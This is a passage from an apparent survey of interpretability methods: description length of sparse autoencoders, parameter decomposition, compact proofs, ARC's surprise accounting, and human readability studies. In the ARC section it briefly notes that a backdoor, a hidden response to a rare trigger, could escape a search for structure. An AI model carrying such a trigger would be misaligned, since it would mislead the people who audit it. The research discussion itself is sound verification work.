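Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their proposal on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities that had about the same error on test images. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably increasing the error, which left about 5 bits for each active feature, and computed the total entropy. Unlike the formula, this measure gives frequent features shorter codes.

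They found three regimes:

- Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because they had to send the sizes of so many activations. Their features were small fragments of digits or patterns spread over the whole image.
- Wide SAEs with a low L0 had long descriptions because naming a feature took so many bits. Their features looked like whole digits from the dataset.
- The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

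This is better evidence than the GPT-2 calculation because all the SAEs have the same error, but it is still a small test. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at a sample of them, and didn't measure whether people or models could predict when each one fires. The count also leaves out the dictionary, and this omission matters more with little data. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per pixel every 1,000 features would add about 65 bits per image, which would favour narrower SAEs.

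### When splitting a feature saves bits

As a dictionary grows, an SAE often replaces a general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but others waste space, for example by using dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which two concepts, A and B, are each present or absent. One SAE has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both fire when both concepts are present. The other has three features, for A alone, B alone, and both together, so at most one fires at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well.

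Write p_A and p_B for how often each concept occurs, and q for how often they occur together. The first SAE has an L0 of p_A + p_B and the second has p_A + p_B − q, so the second is always sparser if the concepts ever occur together. The numbers of bits are

- without the split, H(p_A) + H(p_B)
- with the split, H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q)

where H is the entropy of something that is either on or off. Suppose each concept occurs on 10% of inputs.

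| How often A and B occur together | L0 without split | L0 with split | Bits without split | Bits with split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | **0.938** | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | **0.859** |

The split is sparser in both rows, but it shortens the description only in the second. The two description lengths are equal at about 2.5% of inputs, where a quarter of the inputs with A also have B.

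This rule depends on encoding features separately. Both SAEs record the same facts, so a joint code for all the features would need the same number of bits for either SAE. The rule also ignores the bits needed to describe the extra dictionary entry. If a new direction takes 5,376 bits, as in GPT-2, the split in the second row, which saves 0.079 bits per input, would make up for them after about 68,000 inputs, far fewer than researchers usually have.

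Related concepts allow a different saving. An SAE might have one feature for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest instead sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if "animal" is active. This always takes fewer bits, although L0 rises because a bird now activates two features. The saving can be small. If 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those are birds, the total falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per input.

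Grouping features can save more bits. Suppose 64 of 25,000 features are active and each one's size takes 7 bits to send. Sending the features one by one takes about 1,380 bits. If they come in pairs that always fire together, the sender names 32 pairs instead of 64 features, and the total falls to about 880 bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tested groups of this kind on DINOv3, an image model, using the same principle. At equal error, the grouped features took fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and groups of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. But a reader has to understand the two to four numbers in each group together, and the bit count doesn't include that added difficulty.

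Two SAEs can also have practically the same description length and error but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and about 31 active. By the formula above, they all take roughly 650 bits per token. One SAE in each pair also learned to preserve linear readouts, quantities that a weighted sum of the activations can recover. On average, the difference between its readouts and those of the original activations was 10.6% to 11.4% smaller than for the other SAE, with no increase in reconstruction error. Some readouts got worse, so the better SAE depends on what a researcher wants to read. In a test on another language model, Pythia, features trained this way were no better at representing single concepts.

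### Describing parameters instead of activations

An SAE describes the numbers that a layer produces but not how the network computes them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply description length to the network's parameters, the numbers set by training. They split the full list of parameters into pieces and ask for three things:

- The pieces add up to the original parameters.
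- As few pieces as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The method measures simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. A full 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,536. The method penalises the total rank of the pieces in use on each input.

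For each input, the method estimates how much each piece affects the output, adds up only the most influential pieces, and trains that sum to give the same output as the whole network. Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered the mechanisms with small errors. One of these networks passes many input features through fewer neurons, and each piece the method found there corresponded to one input feature.

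*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) followed with a method that needs less compute, still tested mainly on toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of these matter at each token. Those 205 contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, compared with about 28 million in the model excluding its token tables.

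Lookup tables are a problem here too. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate piece for every input that gives the right output on that input alone. Only one piece would matter at a time, but the pieces would reveal nothing about the network. They rule this out by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the pieces that don't matter is wholly or partly removed. The invented pieces would fail this test because leaving some of them in place on inputs they weren't built for would ruin the output.

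The same requirement discourages feature splitting, because near-copies of a piece would add up to too large an effect if some of them stayed in. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times the original number of pieces, and it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time. They also tested transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. In one type of transcoder, 57.0% of the features in a small dictionary had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times larger, compared with 2.7% for the parameter pieces.

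The decomposition is only approximate. The original model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token, is 2.71 nats. Keeping only the pieces that matter raises the loss by 0.23 nats (0.33 bits) per token to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The protection against lookup tables is also partial. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces that supposedly didn't matter, the model's predictions changed moderately after 20 steps of search and drastically after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would be too strict a demand, but don't know how much is enough.

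The parameter pieces gave a lower loss than ordinary transcoders for the same number of active parts, whether these were counted as features, features per layer or parameters. But ordinary transcoders learn to match each layer separately, while the decomposition learns to match the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the final output too, the best ones did better than the parameter pieces, raising the loss by 0.23 instead of 0.42 in one comparison. However, when these transcoders were tested under slightly different conditions from those in training, their errors grew by a factor of 3 to 20, while those of the parameter pieces barely changed.

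Bushnaq and colleagues also use bits to decide which pieces to merge into larger components. If there are k components, and component i matters on sᵢ tokens and has rank rᵢ, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

The log₂ k term is the number of bits needed to name a component, and α sets how much the component's complexity counts. Merging two rank-one pieces saves bits when both are needed, because only one component has to be named, but it adds unnecessary complexity when only one is needed. With 10,000 components, two equally common pieces should merge if α is below 6.6 when each occurs in half the cases where the other does, and if α is below 60 when each occurs in 90% of them. The method doesn't determine α, and a penalty per concept has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the merged components.

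They want a short description of the computation, and they call the length of the parameters in use "merely a proxy measure" for it. They also suggest training a version with adjustable detail, so a reader could start with a short, simplified account and add pieces until it matched the network.

### The cost of saying what each part means

None of these bit counts includes the labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features themselves as the explanation and note that putting them into words would take a further step. In Sharkey's terms, the bit counts measure only the mathematical description.

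Adding the feature labels would hardly change the total description length. At 10 words per label and 10 bits per word, labels for 25,000 features take 2.5 million bits, about 2% of the bits in the dictionary. Spread over 10 million tokens, they add a quarter of a bit per token. But a person would have to read 250,000 words to read them all.

Errors in the labels matter more. Suppose the receiver uses the texts and labels to predict which features fire. In the GPT-2 example, recording which features are active takes about 650 of the roughly 1,110 bits per token, ignoring order and treating all features as equally common. Perfect labels would save all 650 bits, and useless ones would save none. The share of bits saved would measure how well the labels explain the SAE, and researchers could use it to choose between dictionaries. A wide dictionary of narrow features might do better on this measure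 than on the original one if its features were easier to label accurately.

Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write an eight-word label for each of 10,000 pieces of the decomposed language model, using up to 30 examples of texts where the piece mattered. Although the labels total about 80,000 words, they found that the labels missed the tendency of two pieces in the second layer to be active on the tokens just after the start of a text.

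Some parts of a network may not have a short label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied a language model whose weights are mostly zero, a design meant to make the remaining connections easier to follow. They found a single short description of a weight's use in 12% to 31% of cases. For the other weights, counting how many are in use would make the description look short, even though nobody could yet say briefly what those weights do.

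## Proof length and the surprise an explanation leaves

A label can score well on a thousand texts and fail on the next one. Some researchers therefore use a stricter test and ask whether an explanation of a network helps them prove how well the network performs on all possible inputs. They measure the number of steps in the proof and the performance it guarantees, which correspond roughly to a label's length and predictive accuracy.

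### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

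The weights turned out to follow a simple algorithm. The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the answer. Given 5, 9, 40 and 12, it attends almost entirely to 40 and outputs 40.

A proof in this setting includes a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. It also includes a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

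At one extreme, a program that tries all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs gets the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. At the other, a program that always returns zero gives a valid but uninformative lower bound, since no network is less than 0% accurate. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs, including the one that tries every input, which differ in the accuracy they guarantee and the computation they need. The table gives three of them, along with the program that returns zero.

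| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Always return zero | almost none | 0% | not given |

The last column is their measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour in full, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained.

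The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The proof uses the fact that these one-head networks must be right on a complicated input if they are right on certain simpler ones. For 5, 9, 40 and 12, the simpler inputs keep the largest number (40) and the last number (12), and use at most one other value in the remaining places. That leaves at most 262,144 combinations of three values. The program also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because these networks almost ignore order. The proof takes about four million times less work than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 points lower.

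The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three values, so they assume that the network handles every number far below the largest as badly as it handles the worst of them. They also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, and these worst cases may never occur together. For example, suppose the network's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two parts, and both depend on whether some number is odd or even. A proof might then add the first part's value when the number is odd to the second part's value when it is even.

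| | First part | Second part | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |
| Even | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |

The real margin is never below 9. A proof that takes the worst value in each column gets 0 and −1, so it has to allow for a margin of −1, which would be a wrong answer. Moving the average of the second part into the first fixes this. The first part is then 10 in both rows, the second is never below −1, and the proof gets the right minimum of 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". Without it, the sub-cubic proof in the table guarantees only 34.9%.

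The sub-cubic proofs use the whole account of the algorithm, while the cubic proof uses only part of it. So a proof can get shorter as the explanation behind it gets longer. The more detailed account of this network made the proof less work to check, whereas a longer label only takes longer to read.

But the account is not exact, and the guarantee depends on how closely it fits the network. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the network's table of attention scores with a single pattern, "attend by size". With equally long proofs, the guarantee was higher for networks where this pattern accounted for more of the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi like compact proofs because the method tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. Gross and colleagues concede that the proofs didn't teach them anything qualitatively new about the networks.

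### Why small errors add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller matrices. A shorter proof would avoid multiplying them out by keeping the main pattern in each and treating the rest as noise. The noise in each matrix is small, but the proof has to allow for the pieces of noise combining in the most harmful way possible. The error bound that Gross and colleagues got was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In another part of the network, a crude error bound cut a guarantee of 63.3% to 0.0003%.

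If 100 unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, most of them cancel, and their total is typically about 10 in size. A proof that uses no information about how the errors are related has to allow for a total of 100. Multiple layers make this gap worse. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds an error of 1, the proof's bound after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real error stays close to 1 throughout.

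Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise doesn't build up in a network. If they are right, a person could understand everything that matters about a network's algorithm and still have no short proof, because the proof would also need an explanation of the parts that don't matter.

### Later proofs

Jason Gross and other collaborators have since tried the method on harder tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Other researchers had already worked out what each network's 512 neurons compute together, but only by running them on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The exact area has a known formula, so the proof only has to put an upper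 limit on the gap between the rectangles and the curve, which it can do without trying the inputs.

For the four main components of the calculation, the proof's upper limits on the gap were 48% to 70% of the exact area. Yip and colleagues measured the real gaps by trying every input and found that they were 3% to 5%. Limits below 100% are still informative, but these are at least ten times too high. One reason is that overestimates of the area in one place partly cancel underestimates next to them, and Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to count the cancellation.

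Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks receive two ways of reordering five objects and have to output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of networks like these, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed.

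Their program reads the network together with an explanation of it, then does the following:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer. The idealised network is so symmetrical that checking one input settles this for all 14,400.
3. Limit how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones.
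4. Count the inputs on which the preference is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

On 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. A similar program based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed only 0% or more for all 100.

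The program must give a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can't raise the result. Scores for labels lack this protection, because a judge that guesses well can make a bad label look good. The earlier team had tested its explanation by altering parts of the network and observing the effect, but these experiments gave little protection either. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not fit the explanation, the results still appeared to support the explanation.

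Many of the networks without a guarantee computed something slightly different from what the new explanation describes. The 55 networks with no such deviation had an average guarantee of 91.7%. But a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may use more pessimistic estimates than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier explanation contains correct observations about the neurons, even though they could prove nothing with it.

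In all of these cases, someone had to write the proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE except that one set of features rebuilds the activations of many layers at once. The proof moves through the network layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by the most the next layer could stretch it, then adding the new error from that layer. Some of this new error comes from interactions between features, because several features can act on the same neuron and their combined effect isn't the sum of what each would do alone.

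The guarantees are still worthless for a whole network. They are informative only within a single layer of neurons, in a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. More usefully, training can reduce the interactions. With an added penalty on them, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, the features were about as easy to label as those of the ordinary crosscoder. A judge using the labels recognised 88% of activating examples and 92% of non-activating ones, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary crosscoder.

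### Best guesses instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the original work on compact proofs but thinks such guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published at the same time as the compact proofs paper, argues that proof is too strict a notion. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with why the network works.

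The missing part of the proof is usually a reason to think that nothing special is going on, which is very hard to prove. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it. They argue informally that the digits show no pattern, so we should expect each one to appear as often as it would in a random sequence.

ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on whatever structure somebody has pointed out, with the default assumption that there is no other structure. For the 100 errors above, the best guess is a total of about 10, unless somebody notices that the errors tend to point the same way. Interpretability researchers already reason like this. If one neuron detects curves and feeds strongly into a second neuron, they conclude that the second one detects curves too,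 without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

ARC also tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of several numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and the resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

A heuristic explanation can be wrong, however. If the 100 errors do line up and nobody has noticed, the best guess of 10 is badly mistaken, while the proof's limit of 100 still holds. ARC hopes to make this unlikely by searching thoroughly for structure. Whether that is enough depends on what somebody wants to know. An estimate of average accuracy can tolerate a few missed patterns, but a backdoor, a hidden response to a rare trigger, is the sort of structure that a search might miss. ARC therefore expects to have to build the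 explanation while the network is training.

### Surprise accounting

A proof's length and its guarantee are in different units. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a measure in bits that it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the times something in the explanation happened to work out, or equivalently the free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. Their sum resembles the two-part code of minimum description length.

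ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each receive all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate does so if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

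With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so it carries one bit of surprise. The total is 256 bits, and a brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so a TRUE output now has a probability of 0.75. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit. The total is

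1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Each of the eight inputs enters one half through a NOT gate and the other half without one. The two halves match on all the later wires. There are 15 pairs of wires to compare, so this part of the explanation takes 15 bits.

Because of this pattern, the halves tend to disagree. The two copies of an input always have opposite values, which is a correlation of −1. After the first layer of gates, the correlation between matching wires is −0.5. This is because nobody has yet compared the gates themselves. If two matching gates are of different types, the opposition survives, and if they are of the same type, it disappears on average. The correlation halves again at each layer, and is −0.125 when the wires reach the final gate. An OR gate fails only when both inputs are FALSE, which now happens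 with probability 0.21875 instead of 0.25. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125, and the total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

That is an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit for 15 more facts. A search that required a clear gain at every step, as the stopping rule for weighted lists of concepts does, would have stopped here.

The last step is to compare the gates. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together with the NOT pattern, this means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, because "not both" is the same as "at least one is not". Whatever the input, one half outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

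| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There is probably no explanation with a total surprise much below 23 bits, because the 23-bit explanation lists the same choices the circuit's designer made. The designer chose the top half at random, built the bottom half as its negation, and joined them with an OR. ARC suggests that, in general, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better one. For a trained network, the selection is what training did to the weights.

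The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but the two middle ones are not. Knowing that the final gate is an OR does not rule out a FALSE output, but it removes more than half of the surprise. The measure therefore gives partial credit to an explanation that cannot be used to prove anything useful.

### When a lookup table is good enough

Surprise accounting also gives a way to decide when a lookup table counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. With no explanation, its correct answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is the same. If the answers really have no pattern, no explanation has a lower total, and ARC considers the table good enough. The network stored the facts one by one, so there is nothing more to understand about why it gets them right.

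Now suppose the 1,000 questions are whether each number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, and the network has learned a way of testing for primes. An explanation of that method might take 200 bits, which is much shorter than the table. How good the table is as an explanation therefore depends on what other explanations are available. A reader might judge the table more harshly, since nobody learns much from reading 1,000 answers, but the measure counts how much structure an explanation has missed, and a long explanation may have missed none.

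### Which circuits to compare with

The 1-bit figure for the final OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. A reader of ARC's post objected that there are other kinds of gate. Sixteen gates are possible with two inputs, so picking one takes 4 bits, and the second explanation would total 110.25 bits instead of 107.25.

The calculation compares the circuit with a "reference class" of circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate. Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed that the choice of this class was somewhat arbitrary. He called this an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise, and said that the problem was still unresolved in a paper ARC was preparing.

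Changing the reference class can change which of two explanations has the lower total. If the class gave each wire a NOT gate only a quarter of the time, two matching wires would agree with probability 0.625 and differ with probability 0.375, so the pattern of 7 matches and 8 differences would take about 16.1 bits instead of 15. The third explanation would then total 108.2 bits, more than the second. The full explanation would still have the lowest total by a wide margin, at 24.1 bits. The choice of reference class, like the choice of programming language in Kolmogorov complexity, matters most when the explanations are short or have similar totals.

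Another reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. Hilton answered that the two apply the same basic idea to different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for some data. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, it would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, because no circuit is shorter. That circuit predicts the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with all its ANDs, ORs and NOTs, also always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the original circuit is given and the goal is to explain its output.

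### How small the understood networks are

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, as test cases for people who hope to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but has not succeeded. The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces has 67 million parameters.

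Here, an explanation is an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from its weights, without sampling its answers. It counts as full understanding when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the network. That number can't exceed the size of the weights in bits. For example, if the 432 parameters take 32 bits each, an explanation with a total surprise above 13,824 bits can't count as full understanding.

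The networks that ARC has studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on whether a certain quantity is positive or negative, and six simple rules determine that quantity, each for a different range of inputs. Four of the rules always give the right answer. The other two would as well if two numbers inside each rule were exactly equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048, which causes the errors.

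ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and the rough sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which of two numbers is larger in each of the four reliable rules
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two rules, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, and the estimate leaves almost nothing unexplained. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of selection that went into the network, because training probably had to make those numbers nearly equal.

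This explanation checks each rule in turn. The number of rules grows exponentially as the list gets longer, so the same method on a larger network would soon take far more bits than the weights. For the network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The network with 432 parameters takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 neurons have a clear role. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and another does the same but leaves out one of the recent numbers. Extending this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and they hadn't worked out how much error their approximations introduced. They had found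 a good, readable algorithm for the task, but not an explanation of the trained network.

ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding of these networks, but it now focuses more on a simpler comparison of how close an estimate gets to the network's true accuracy for a given amount of computation, and whether it does at least as well as running the network on random inputs. ARC thinks even matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network, and full understanding would be harder still.

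A later overview of ARC's research, written by one of its researchers as a personal view, doesn't mention surprise accounting. The central idea is now the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that for any type of network, some method can estimate its behaviour from its weights at least as well as sampling can. ARC wants such estimates because a catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in any sample. For simple networks with randomly chosen weights, ARC has a method that beats sampling.

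Description length matters again when the network is not random, because the estimate then needs advice about the structure that training added. ARC's current best guess is that this advice should be some form of compression. One candidate is sophistication, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only the structured part of an object's description, not the part that looks random. The researcher calls many of these thoughts half-baked because ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher adds that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

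## How much explanation people can use

A computer can count the bits in an explanation or the steps in a proof, but only a test on people can show whether they can use it. An explanation is readable if a person can understand it and use it, for example, to predict what a component will do on a new input or notice when something has gone wrong. An explanation can be pleasant or reassuring without being readable, and in several experiments people preferred or trusted explanations that didn't help them.

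Most of these experiments explain a small model or a single decision rather than a neuron, but they provide the best available figures on how extra length affects readers.

### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested three ways of using an explanation:

- Simulation: predict the system's answer for a given input.
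- Verification: check whether a proposed answer agrees with the explanation.
- Counterfactual: work out whether a change to the input would make the answer right or wrong.

The explanations were sets of rules about what an alien wants to eat. Under one rule, for example, a grumpy alien on a rainy day might want dairy or vegetables. A second version replaced the foods with medicines. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

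Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one thing at a time. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task. The table gives the average effect on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds (food) | Extra seconds (medicine) |
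|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the reader has to work out before applying the rules, slowed people about as much as five or six extra lines. The effect of new concepts was statistically clear in both versions. The effects of lines and terms were clear in only one version, and the effect of repetition wasn't clear in either.

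None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably handled harder explanations by taking longer. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. A reader can make up for the length of one explanation by taking more time, but would probably make more mistakes with a thousand labels to read in a day.

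In the experiment on length, the type of question mattered more than the length of the explanation. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth as high. The usual scores for labels test only simulation, so a person might do well with a label on that test and still be unable to say what change to a text would switch the feature off.

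People also rated explanations as harder to use when they were longer or had more new concepts, which matches the response times. But finishing sooner raised their hourly pay, which may partly explain the ratings.

### How a known name shortens a formula

People can hold about seven items in mind at once, according to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, but one item can contain a lot. In an example from Lage and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Psychologists call this kind of grouping chunking.

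A person who reads Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formula for unit 106 as "sports fields, but not football fields" has reduced ten items to two. They can then predict that the neuron will fire on a cricket ground, which isn't in the formula. That prediction might be wrong, because the phrase covers more than the formula does.

Chunking works here because the reader already knows what a sports field is, which isn't true of a newly named concept. Lage and colleagues either gave each new concept a name, defined on its own line, or wrote it out in full wherever the rules used it. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the names, which the researchers had expected to help.

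One possible reason for the slowdown is that a reader has to find the definition and then go back to the rule. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which describes an earlier round of these experiments, reports the same slowdown and suggests the extra line was partly responsible. Readers also had little chance to learn the names, because each appeared only twice in a set of rules and every question was about a different alien.

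If learning a name takes a minute and each later use saves five seconds, the name saves time overall only after it has been used more than 12 times. Using a new word in many labels therefore matters for reading time as well as for length.

### Seeing the numbers inside a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see how a model works. In four experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its multipliers and predictions or only its predictions. All the versions predicted the same prices for the apartments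 used to compare the groups, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the two-feature model with its multipliers were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight multipliers were the worst, behind even people who saw none. The full explanation was accurate but apparently too much to use.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it well. On ordinary apartments, they followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. In the first experiment, this was true even though people reported more confidence in the simple, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

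The models also made a mistake that a person could catch. They added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Seeing the multipliers made people worse at correcting this mistake in some experiments but not in others.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Worse with visible multipliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
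| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own price first | No |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits the fourth experiment, where a one-line warning removed the effect. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's price. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing the multipliers made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model.

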